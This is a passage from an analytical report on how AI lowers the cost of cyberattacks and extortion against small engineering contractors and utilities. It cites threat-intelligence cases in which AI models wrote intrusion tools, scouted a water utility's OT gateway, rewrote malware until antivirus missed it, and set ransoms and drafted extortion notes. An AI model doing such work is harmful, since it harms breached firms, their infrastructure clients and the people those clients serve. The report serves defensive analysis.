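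| Calpine, 2013 | Passwords stolen along with drawings of control devices | The same hackers took a university's housing files |
| Russian campaign, 2016–2018 | Copied settings for connecting to control systems | No physical impact found by July 2018 |
| Littleton, 2023 | Stayed for over 300 days and collected OT data | Never reached the control systems |
| QTFY, seized in 2026 | Remote-control malware in Taiwan's energy sector in 2021 | Very broad targeting, and no destructive tools seen |

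Commercial espionage explains the Telvent intrusion well, but it is a poor explanation for Littleton, because a competitor would learn little from 300 days in a utility that serves two towns. It also doesn't explain why the Russian attackers copied connection settings, which are useful only to someone who wants to get back into that particular system.

Routine collection is harder to rule out, because a collector who takes everything will also take the files that a saboteur needs. Some files are better evidence of planned sabotage than others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one in five state intrusions into utilities is preparation for sabotage and the rest are routine collection. If 90 percent of saboteurs and 60 percent of collectors take wiring diagrams, then finding that an intruder took them raises the chance of sabotage planning only from 20 to 27 percent. If 80 percent of saboteurs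 but only 20 percent of collectors copy connection settings, then finding that an intruder copied them raises the chance from 20 to 50 percent. A stolen drawing alone is weak evidence of motive, and the evidence from most thefts from contractors is roughly this weak.

A fourth possibility is that the intrusions are a warning. A 2018 article carried by the Belfer Center reported that US intelligence officials thought Russian hackers wanted to show they could disrupt the grid. *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2019) reports that the United States has itself placed code in the Russian grid, partly to warn President Putin. But a warning only works if the other side notices it, and the attackers in the 2016 to 2018 campaign deleted logs and disguised their accounts. They seem to have wanted to keep their access.

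The evidence for preparation is strongest in the Russian campaign, because of the connection settings and because Russian state hackers have attacked industrial equipment elsewhere. The same set of charges accuses an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute of installing malware in the safety system of a foreign refinery in 2017, which caused two emergency shutdowns. The evidence is next strongest for Littleton. For Calpine and QTFY, routine collection is at least as good an explanation as preparation.

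The purpose can also change after the theft. Robert M. Lee, a former US Air Force cyber operations officer, said the Calpine drawings would make an attack much easier if relations with Iran worsened. A substation layout that an agency collected out of habit in 2013 could still help a military planner in 2026 if the substation hasn't changed much. An owner whose contractor loses drawings to a state group therefore gains little from working out why the group took them, because it has to change the passwords and look for intruders whatever the motive.

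### Whether criminals sell engineering data to governments

A criminal who breaks into a contractor for money could help a saboteur if a government buys the stolen files. Such a sale would connect thefts like the one from Pickett to the state campaigns, and make small contractors' archives much more dangerous than one would expect from the criminals' motives.

The best evidence that governments buy stolen data comes from the QTFY case. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that the Nanjing company "sells stolen data and hacking services to Chinese military and intelligence agencies". The FBI says QTFY also had customers outside the Chinese government but didn't identify them. CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* reports that the company received payments from China's Ministry of State Security. In their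 joint advisory, the FBI, NSA and CNMF say that QTFY's members bought and sold access to victims' networks on Chinese freelance markets.

So at least one government buys from private hackers, and those hackers trade with others. But the advisory doesn't report any sales of engineering data on these markets, and a company with intelligence agencies as regular clients is very different from a stranger who auctions files on a Russian-language forum. The reported Iranian link of Sentap, the seller of the Pickett files, doesn't resolve either problem, since someone can work from Iran without working for its government.

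A government may also not need to buy the Pickett files. The asking price is small for an intelligence agency, but an agency that can buy the same stolen password can log in to the portal itself. It might still prefer to buy the files if the portal has since closed, or if it wants the break-in to look like an ordinary crime.

Nobody has publicly shown that a government bought a contractor's drawings from a criminal. Investigators could probably prove such a sale by finding a contractor's project folders on a server that a state group uses, much as Wallace found the Calpine files, if the folders were still recognisable as the seller's copy. A traced bitcoin payment would also be proof. Private sales leave few public traces, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that such sales don't happen.

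## How AI lowers the cost of finding and entering small firms

Criminals, unlike governments, need their attacks to make money, so the chance of success times the payoff has to exceed the cost. As an invented example, suppose an attempt on the 12-person protection specialist has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $50,000, for an expected return of $5,000. If the attempt costs $20,000 in skilled labour, the criminal loses $15,000 on average and leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the criminal makes $3,000 on average, and the firm becomes worth attacking even though nothing about it has changed.

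A smaller saving might not put the specialist at greater risk, because a $10,000 attempt would still cost more than its expected return. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a firm must be worth at least $200,000 to an attacker to justify a $20,000 attempt, but only $20,000 to justify a $2,000 one. The lower cost therefore exposes firms worth between $20,000 and $200,000, which probably include many small contractors because their profits are modest.

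### Why attackers left weak firms alone

Weak protection is not enough to attract criminals, or most small firms would have lost their files years ago. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) address the similar question of why most internet users appear to come to no harm in a given year. They argue that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make money on average across all of them. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Many attacks therefore lose money even when there are plenty of profitable targets.

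AI can make it profitable for criminals to search for small contractors to extort. Suppose that four out of 1,000 surveying firms would each pay $50,000 to keep their files private, and that a criminal has to spend $300 of labour on each firm to find out which four. The search costs $300,000 and brings in at most $200,000, so the criminal loses money. If an AI model does the research for $3 a firm, the search costs $3,000 and could be profitable.

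Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes attacks that take about the same effort however many people they reach, such as a mass email, from attacks that take effort for each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and so has to pick victims worth much more than average. Such victims are rare when value is concentrated, as with wealth in the United States, where by Herley's figure fewer than 2 percent of people are above the average. On this account, small firms escaped targeted attacks because each attack took too much of the attacker's time, and they can lose that protection if attacks become quicker, even if the firms themselves change nothing.

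*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could let an attacker reach many victims and still tailor the attack to each. It applies the same reasoning to software. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. A drawing-exchange program that only a few hundred design firms use may have escaped attack for that reason.

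An attacker can also tolerate an error rate that no engineer could accept in relay settings. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a tenth of the attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value.

Carlini and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that models were still worse than expert humans at finding and exploiting flaws. Models have improved a great deal since then. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day attack code that the group believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. The code let someone with a valid password skip the second login step (MFA) in a popular administration tool, so MFA would not have protected a firm that ran the tool if attackers already had a password. The criminals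 planned to use the code on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the flaw first.

### Costs that AI doesn't cut

The computing needed for an attack already costs very little. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which a language model runs an entire extortion attack for about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. The paper predicts that such automation will make it profitable to extort smaller victims whom gangs used to ignore. Some attackers steal access to the AI instead of paying for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone political activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid AI account.

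But a criminal has expenses beyond the $0.70 for the model's work. The table splits the hypothetical $20,000 attempt into parts, on the assumption that AI cuts every kind of labour by 90 percent.

| Part of the attempt | Cost before AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the firm | $3,000 | $300 |
| Preparing emails and software | $5,000 | $500 |
| Working inside the network | $8,000 | $800 |
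| Collecting and laundering the payment | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Risk of arrest, as a cost | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Total | $20,000 | $5,600 |

The expected return is $5,000, so the attempt still loses $600 on average. For the cost to fall to $2,000, the last two items would have to shrink as well. A gang that attacks many firms can use one laundering arrangement for all of them, which lowers the cost of each attempt, though every extra victim gives the police another case to investigate. AI could also change the expected return. It may raise the payoff by helping thieves sort files and set ransoms, and it may lower the chance of success if defenders use it well.

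Attacks with stolen passwords, like those by Zestix, were already cheap before AI. If such an attempt costs $500, it was already profitable without AI, which can save the attacker a few hundred dollars at most. AI should therefore make the biggest difference for firms whose passwords haven't leaked, because breaking into them takes research, a convincing email or a software flaw.

Most of the evidence on these savings comes from companies that sell AI or security. An exception is *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It lists lower costs for attackers, a larger pool of attackers and less time for defenders to respond among the main consequences of new AI capabilities for infrastructure. The review synthesizes other work qualitatively, so it supports the direction of these changes but doesn't measure their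 size.

### Finding the firms behind an owner

An attacker who wants to reach a utility through a contractor must first identify its contractors. In the Russian campaign of 2016 to 2018, a person went through suppliers' websites. Attackers now give some of this work to AI. Google saw them ask models for detailed organisation charts and the third-party relationships of large companies. For a transmission company, those relationships could well include the firms that survey its lines and maintain its substations.

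The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state groups using Gemini, Google's AI model, to research targets. An Iranian group used it to research potential business partners and find a credible pretext for approaching a target. A North Korean group looked up technical job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. An unidentified group looked for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent fraudulent emails to all the accounts it had found.

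These findings come from what Google can see of Gemini's use and from its investigations of break-ins. Google cannot see what the same attackers asked other companies' models, and it gives no figure for how many attackers asked about third parties. The attackers were most interested in finance, internal security and human resources departments, not engineering. As of February, Google had not seen state groups achieve a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. Attackers could have found most of the information with a search engine, and AI mainly saved them time.

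Time matters more when an attacker wants to cover thousands of firms. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, that ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to download public web pages. The pages included contract postings on US military and government sites. Other software then summarised the material and scored its value. Contract postings often show which firm won a job and what the job was, so an attacker can use them to connect a small contractor to an owner without breaking into either one's systems.

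This group targeted about 50 organisations worldwide, but the break-ins its members carried out by hand were all in China. Anthropic doesn't report that the group used the contract postings to attack any contractor. The case shows that a small team can monitor such postings around the clock, which would have been tedious for people.

### An espionage campaign that went through suppliers

The same report by Anthropic covers a Russian-speaking group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. That figure includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance, so it isn't a count of break-ins. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking operation.

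The group used AI at every stage. AI workflows set up websites, sent fraudulent emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Agents also checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rewrote it until they no longer did. Human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. Spies used to have to build a new tool each time security companies learned to recognise an old one. If agents can do that work, replacing a tool takes less human effort, and a small contractor that relies on antivirus software loses some of its protection.

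Contractors put owners at risk because they hold sensitive data and because attackers can use them to reach others. The group exploited suppliers in both ways. It stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, along with a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and then spent several days working out the product's design and which suppliers it depended on. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to reach guests of interest, including Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

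The drone suppliers are the closest match to a small engineering contractor in any of these AI cases, but Anthropic doesn't give their size, and they make products rather than design substations. It is also unclear how much the group would have achieved without AI. Russian state hackers reached American utilities through an excavation company's email account in 2017, before such models existed. Carlini and colleagues expected well-funded state groups to gain little from the models of 2025, because those groups already had the people they needed. The automation probably lets the same number of people handle more victims.

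Anthropic has mixed interests in publishing such cases, which advertise its ability to catch misuse but also show customers and regulators that its product helped spies. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, so they show what attackers can do with AI but not what most of them do.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give a less selective picture in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarised what the user did and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques.

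Most users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used the model to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Attackers used AI heavily for "preparing emails and software" and much less for "working inside the network", the largest item in the cost table.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share with a medium or higher score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Requests for help with phishing became less common, while requests for help listing the accounts in a network, which attackers usually do once they are inside, became more common. Some of these requests came from people with little skill.

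The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, so it excludes attackers who used other companies' models or ran an open model on their own computers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Anthropic devised the risk score, which adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Because the score adds these instead of multiplying them, an account can score points for working malware even if nobody has used it. The study also doesn't sort victims by size, so it can't show whether AI is shifting attacks towards small firms.

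By September, Anthropic was describing attackers who left more of the work inside victims' systems to AI agents. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a gang known for data extortion, took about 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in roughly 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. One affiliate had broken into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. A contractor that stores its drawings with such a provider could have them stolen without making any mistake itself.

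None of Anthropic's cyber cases involved Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, so the savings that attackers achieved may be a low estimate of what is possible now.

### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

In January 2026, someone with no apparent knowledge of industrial equipment broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The break-in was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, the industrial security company that had helped the Littleton utility, to analyse those from the Monterrey break-in. Dragos published its analysis in *AI in the Breach*.

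Dragos examined more than 350 artifacts, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker relied on commercial models, using Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write it up in Spanish. Claude wrote all of the central tool, a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, and kept revising it as parts failed or succeeded. Dragos estimates that this cut development time from days or weeks to hours.

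The attacker asked Claude to gather information about the office network, without mentioning the operational technology (OT) that runs the water system. Claude found a server that passes data between the two, identified its purpose, classified it as a valuable target and looked for a way in. A single password protected the login page. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and ran an automated attempt to guess the password, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT.

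Until recently, a thief who broke into a utility to steal customer records might have passed this server without knowing what it was. That ignorance protected the equipment to some extent, and it protected contractors too. In the invented project, a criminal who gets into the maintenance firm's network may not know what a relay is, or that the firm's remote login leads to one. If the criminal learns this from an AI model's output without having asked about it, an ordinary theft becomes a possible route to a substation.

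Dragos saw no new OT-specific techniques. The tools used publicly documented methods, and Dragos says it doesn't currently see AI carrying out autonomous attacks that disrupt infrastructure. Dragos sells OT monitoring, so it has an interest in its conclusion that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough on their own. Its finding of no new OT-specific techniques is more credible because it goes against that interest.

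Claude had to guess the password, and the login attempt failed. This may show that an ordinary password can stop an AI-assisted intruder, but an attacker who had taken a working password from a contractor's laptop wouldn't have needed to guess. The evidence is unusually good because Gambit recovered the attacker's own scripts. However, it comes from only one case, and the victim was a big city's utility, not a small firm.

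### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies, including the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency, warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers. *AI-fueled attacks pose 'active threat' to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* (Starks, 2026) reports that the attackers look for poorly protected controllers exposed to the internet and disguise their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to develop such scripts. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, said it was the first CISA advisory he had seen that described a malicious actor using AI scripts against operational technology.

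The agencies called this an active threat, but the activity they described was reconnaissance and capability development by unidentified attackers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The news accounts give no count of victims or measure of the time saved. Siemens said that it had not identified an increase in attacks and that the advisory described new ways to exploit possible misconfigurations, not new flaws in its controllers. Siemens wants customers to trust its products, but its account and the agencies' warning can both be true if the attackers were still preparing.

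The warning matters to contractors that install and maintain such controllers. An exposed device was always a risk, but an attacker needed to know how to communicate with it. If a script can now supply that knowledge, leaving a controller reachable from the internet for convenience is more dangerous than it was five years ago. The remedy has not changed, and Garcia noted that the agencies recommended traditional defences rather than AI.

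### More recorded flaws, and how many of them attackers use

Attackers aren't exploiting a growing share of known software flaws, although they might be expected to if AI makes break-ins cheaper. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found that the share had stayed near 1.4 percent, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. The number of flaws recorded in the public CVE catalogue in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, and AI found many of them. Cornelißen cites a separate count of 48,150 for 2025, so the annual number has roughly doubled.

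In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) compared the first half of 2026 with the previous six months and found 45 percent more recorded flaws but only 10 percent more exploited ones. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for other flaws. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI has been "real but modest". This conclusion suits VulnCheck's business, because the company helps customers decide which flaws they can safely ignore, but the counts are more useful than a general warning.

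An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, suggests why the number of exploited flaws doesn't rise in step with the number recorded. Developing an attack on a flaw takes a lot of initial work, so an attacker who already has one that works has little reason to develop another. The model predicts that mass attackers will mostly exploit one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and be slow to take up new ones. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions.

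Even if the exploited share stays at 1.4 percent, the number of exploited flaws grows as more flaws are recorded. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives the share as 1.9 percent for the first half of 2025. If recorded flaws double while the share falls from 1.9 to 1.4 percent, the number of exploited flaws still rises by almost half. The increase seems to have sped up. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June, about 83 a month, and Cornelißen gives VulnCheck's total for the year as 1,363 by mid-November. If both figures use the same definition, the monthly rate from July to mid-November was more than twice as high.

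Google's data also show an increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, or about 18 a month, against 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Google's totals are much lower than VulnCheck's, presumably because it counts differently. Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws, rather than to a surge in zero-days. One of its analysts thinks AI may be helping these attackers by comparing a program before and after an update to work out what the update fixed.

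By VulnCheck's count, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A contractor without an IT department that installs updates every 90 days would have been ahead of the 2025 median but would be behind the new one. Garrity warns that it is too early to judge the recent flaws, since attackers often take months or years to exploit one.

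These counts can't show whether small firms are in more danger, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. They also leave out logins with stolen passwords, which don't require a flaw. Anthropic reports that most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with compromised credentials. One affiliate used an existing scanning program to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

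### No known AI attack on a small engineering firm

No small engineering contractor is known to have been a victim of these AI-assisted attacks. The drone suppliers are of unknown size and in another industry. The Wi-Fi companies gave attackers a route to their clients but did no engineering. Monterrey's utility is an infrastructure owner, not a contractor. Contractors could have installed the exposed Siemens controllers, but the agencies' warning was about the devices.

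The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that there are no such attacks, because AI companies usually don't name victims, and victims may be unable to tell that an attacker used AI. If a criminal uses a model to research a surveyor's clients and write one convincing email, the surveyor sees only the email. Dragos could describe the AI's role in the Monterrey attack because Gambit had the attacker's scripts, which few victims obtain.

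AI companies such as Anthropic and Google could fill much of this gap by publishing, for each year, the approximate size and industry of the victims they can identify. Anthropic knew enough about 832 banned accounts to classify what each user did. If small firms made up a growing share of victims, that would support the cost model. If their share stayed flat, that would suggest that the attackers' costs AI doesn't cut still protect small firms, or that stolen passwords had already made the vulnerable ones easy to attack.

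## How AI changes the use of stolen files and extortion

Criminals who copy a contractor's files still have to turn them into money. They sort the files, estimate their value, decide whom to threaten, negotiate, and perhaps sell whatever nobody pays to keep private. This work used to take a person's time, and for an engineering archive it also took expertise. Anyone can recognise a payroll spreadsheet, but a thief who opens a folder of relay settings may not know whether they protect a hospital's only power supply or a disused factory's.

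A criminal who hires an engineer to explain stolen files has to pay the engineer and trust them not to go to the police. Using an AI model costs much less, although the company that runs it may notice the misuse and ban the account.

### One criminal and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of AI in these later steps. One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a data extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month. They included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal chose them opportunistically, partly by scanning for exposed devices. He or she didn't lock their computers and threatened only to publish the data Claude had copied.

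Claude helped with the break-ins, but its work afterwards was more unusual. It extracted social security numbers, bank details and patient records from the stolen files, along with a defence contractor's documents that fall under US arms export rules. It then analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom demands. These ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, and were occasionally higher, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and penalties for delay. Each ransom note included the victim's financial figures and number of employees, and made threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry.

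Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation, selling the stolen data to other criminals, and extorting the individuals whose details were in it. Anthropic's examples of these documents are simulated, so they show the kind of text Claude produced, not what any victim received.

One simulated note is addressed to a company with defence contracts, the target most like an engineering firm. The note lists contract numbers, technical specifications and quality records with failure rates, and threatens to send them to regulators, competitors, the press and the company's main customers. It presents a six-figure demand as a fraction of the company's losses if its contracts were cancelled.

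The criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods, but Anthropic says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Anthropic reports what the criminal demanded but not what anyone paid. The case is good evidence that one person with an AI agent can do the work of an extortion team, but it doesn't show that the work was profitable or that Claude set the ransoms well.

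### Later thefts by criminals and governments

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen suspected ShinyHunters affiliates break into software providers and threaten to leak or sell the customers' data as well as the providers' own unless the providers paid. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and posted the stolen material on a public website to increase the pressure.

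Another criminal took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, as a ransom or from buyers on dark web forums. That is roughly $58,000 to $96,000 per gigabyte, compared with about $4,200 per gigabyte for the Pickett files. These are asking prices, but they suggest that sellers price data far more by content than by volume.

AI also helps thieves combine data from different thefts. The lone activist who used stolen API keys built a search engine that matched newly stolen records against older leaks across tens of millions of rows, so users could look up people in a political movement by name. The same approach applied to engineering archives would help match records in the aggregation example, where one site has three different names.

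Some thieves want technical files. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that in one quarter of 2026, Google's incident response unit, Mandiant, handled several extortion cases over stolen source code and AI models. One group stole drug research from a healthcare company and threatened to publish it.

Governments may want stolen data for the information itself rather than for extortion. Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI platforms for tasks that include analysing stolen information, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic found that the Russian-speaking espionage group that stole drone software also used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data.

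Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November that Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that finds flaws, writes attacks and carries them out with nobody directing it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google found victims' data on the hackers' server but didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Neither article describes automated extortion. If break-ins can run unattended, though, thieves will collect files faster than people can read them and will have more reason to use AI for sorting them too.

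The table's third column contains what Anthropic has observed. The last column is inference, since none of these cases involved an infrastructure design firm.

| Step | Former limit | What AI has done | What it could do with an engineering archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Hours of reading | Extracted valuable records and organised hundreds of gigabytes | Group the files by owner and site |
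| Valuing | Knowledge of the victim's industry | Set ransoms from the victims' finances | Pick out the files an owner would most fear losing |
| Choosing whom to threaten | Research into each victim | Proposed extorting individuals named in the files | List every owner in the archive |
| Negotiating | Time and language skills | Written ransom notes and negotiating advice | Write a different letter to each owner |
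| Selling | Contacts and reputation | Helped a criminal develop a shop for stolen payment cards | Write a listing that an informed buyer would believe |

Anthropic found that the attackers in its 2026 cases were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing what they had stolen and deciding how to profit from it.

### How much of an archive a model can read

The files in the 2025 case were largely text and numbers, which language models handle well. Much of an engineering archive is also text, including equipment lists, invoices and emails. Drawings contain text too, in a corner title block that names the client, the site and the revision, so a model can sort most drawings by client without interpreting what they show.

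Survey scans can be easier to search than they look, because the surveyor may already have done the difficult work of coding the conductors by voltage, as Western Power requires. In that case, ordinary software can find every 220,000-volt wire in the point cloud, and an AI agent can write and run it.

A single-line diagram is harder for an AI model to interpret. To establish that a hospital has only one supply, the model has to recognise small symbols, follow lines across several sheets and identify a switch as normally open. Missing one symbol can reverse the answer. A 3D model is similarly difficult to use because the thief has to connect the rooms, doors and cable routes to equipment that may be named only in another file. Reading relay settings often requires the manufacturer's software.

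Neither of Anthropic's reports describes an AI model interpreting a substation's wiring diagram or 3D model. The nearest case is the espionage group's analysis of the stolen drone software, which also revealed the hardware parts list and details of an unannounced product. But the group started from software instead of drawings, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of the analysis people did themselves.

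An extortionist can tolerate more errors from a model than a saboteur can. Suppose a model picks out 50 of an archive's 4,000 drawings as the most sensitive and is wrong about 15 of them. An extortionist can still attach the other 35 to a ransom note, but a saboteur who chose one of the 50 at random would have a 30 percent chance of picking one of the 15 mistakes. Models will therefore probably be useful for extortion before anyone can rely on them to plan an attack. However, a saboteur who knows an engineer could ask them to check the 50 drawings, which would take an afternoon rather than the weeks needed to check all 4,000.

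An engineering firm can test how well AI finds sensitive drawings in its own files. It could have a model running on its own computers sort one finished project, then ask its engineers how many of the sensitive drawings the model found. Uploading the project to an outside AI service would create another copy of the files.

### An archive with five owners

Suppose the 12-person protection specialist in the invented project has kept 60,000 files from thirteen years of work. The clients in the table account for 85 percent of its income, and the rest comes from small jobs that involve nothing sensitive.

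| Owner | Share of the firm's income | Most sensitive files |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission company | 45% | Settings in force at four substations |
| Railway | 25% | Wiring diagrams for power supplies to signals |
| Town water utility | 10% | Address of a modem at a pumping station |
| Hospital | 5% | Diagram of the standby generators |
| Municipal electricity company, a former client | 0% | Settings from 2019, some still in use |

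At 30 seconds a file, a person would need 500 hours to go through the archive, which would cost $20,000 at $40 an hour. A model could do it for $1,200 at two cents a file. The real saving is smaller because a thief would start with the folder names, which cost nothing to read. The model's main advantage is being able to explain why the modem's address matters.

The thief would then know which clients the firm most needs to keep. For the specialist, the main threat is that the transmission company will find out and take its work elsewhere. Suppose losing that work would cost the firm $200,000 in profit over the next few years, and the chance of losing it is 50 percent if the firm doesn't pay. If the owner believes paying would reduce the chance to 10 percent, the thief's silence is worth up to $80,000, slightly more than the lowest demand in the 2025 case. If paying would reduce it only to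 40 percent, silence is worth $20,000 and the firm should refuse.

Former clients are in the worst position. They no longer bring the firm any income, so it has no commercial reason to pay a ransom for their files. It may even be slow to warn them, although the settings in those files still protect their equipment.

All of this pressure depends on the clients not knowing about the theft. If the firm phones all five on the day it finds out, the thief can no longer threaten to tell them. Some may still leave, but paying the thief would then buy only a promise not to publish the files.

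### Demands sent to the clients

The thief could also send demands directly to the owners. Criminals have done this on a large scale with the customers of software suppliers, but the published accounts of the thefts from Pickett, Sargent & Lundy and the other contractors mention no demands to the owners.

The best figures on such demands are about CL0P, a gang that repeatedly attacked file-transfer and business software and then extorted the organisations that used it. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid in each campaign. Coveware helps companies respond to extortion and bases its statistics on its own cases. The last column of the table shows the result of multiplying Coveware's estimates.

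| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | Nearly 25% | About 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Nearly 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

The MOVEit campaign had the lowest payment rate of the first three campaigns but probably the most payers, because it reached so many organisations. A gang can still profit at a low rate if each extra victim takes almost no extra work, and AI reduces that work further. But Coveware recorded a payment rate of zero for the Cleo campaign, and at that rate adding victims brings in no money.

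The stolen Cleo data wasn't very sensitive, but CL0P's next campaign suggests that a thief with more sensitive files, such as relay settings, would not do better at extortion. In 2025 the gang attacked Oracle's E-Business Suite, which often held commercially and operationally sensitive data, and most victims couldn't reconstruct what it had taken. Coveware says these conditions were close to ideal for extortion, yet the campaign had one of the lowest levels of victim engagement and payment of any CL0P campaign.

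An infrastructure owner has an additional reason to refuse to pay a ransom. Once the transmission company knows that someone has copied its relay settings, it has to treat them as exposed and review them, whether or not it pays. The case for paying is better for drawings of things the owner can't change, such as the position of a cable duct, but the owner would still be relying on a criminal to delete every copy.

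Unlike the demands in CL0P's mass campaigns, demands based on five owners' files would be written for each recipient. It is unknown whether a letter that correctly describes the weak point in a substation frightens an owner more than a generic one. The specific letter might also help the owner by showing exactly which files the thief has.

### Fewer victims pay

Extortion in general has become less reliable for criminals. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of the incidents the company handled between July and September ended without a payment. The payment rate rose slightly from the previous quarter but remains near its historic low.

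The share of clients who paid also fell at the security company GuidePoint, from 50 percent to just under 21 percent in a year, according to Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but the average across everyone who received a demand fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. The latest figures cover only 29 negotiations, so about six clients paid.

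*Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites Verizon's finding that 69 percent of ransomware victims refused to pay. It also cites Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency and counted about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, 8 percent less than in 2024. The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by about half over the same period, so the average income per claimed attack fell by nearly 40 percent.

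Attacks have continued to increase even though fewer victims pay. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* that Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, as well as more active gangs. Cheaper attacks would explain why gangs multiply while their income per victim shrinks. If the victim count comes from the gangs' own leak sites, as such counts usually do, it may also have risen because victims who refuse to pay are more likely to be listed there.

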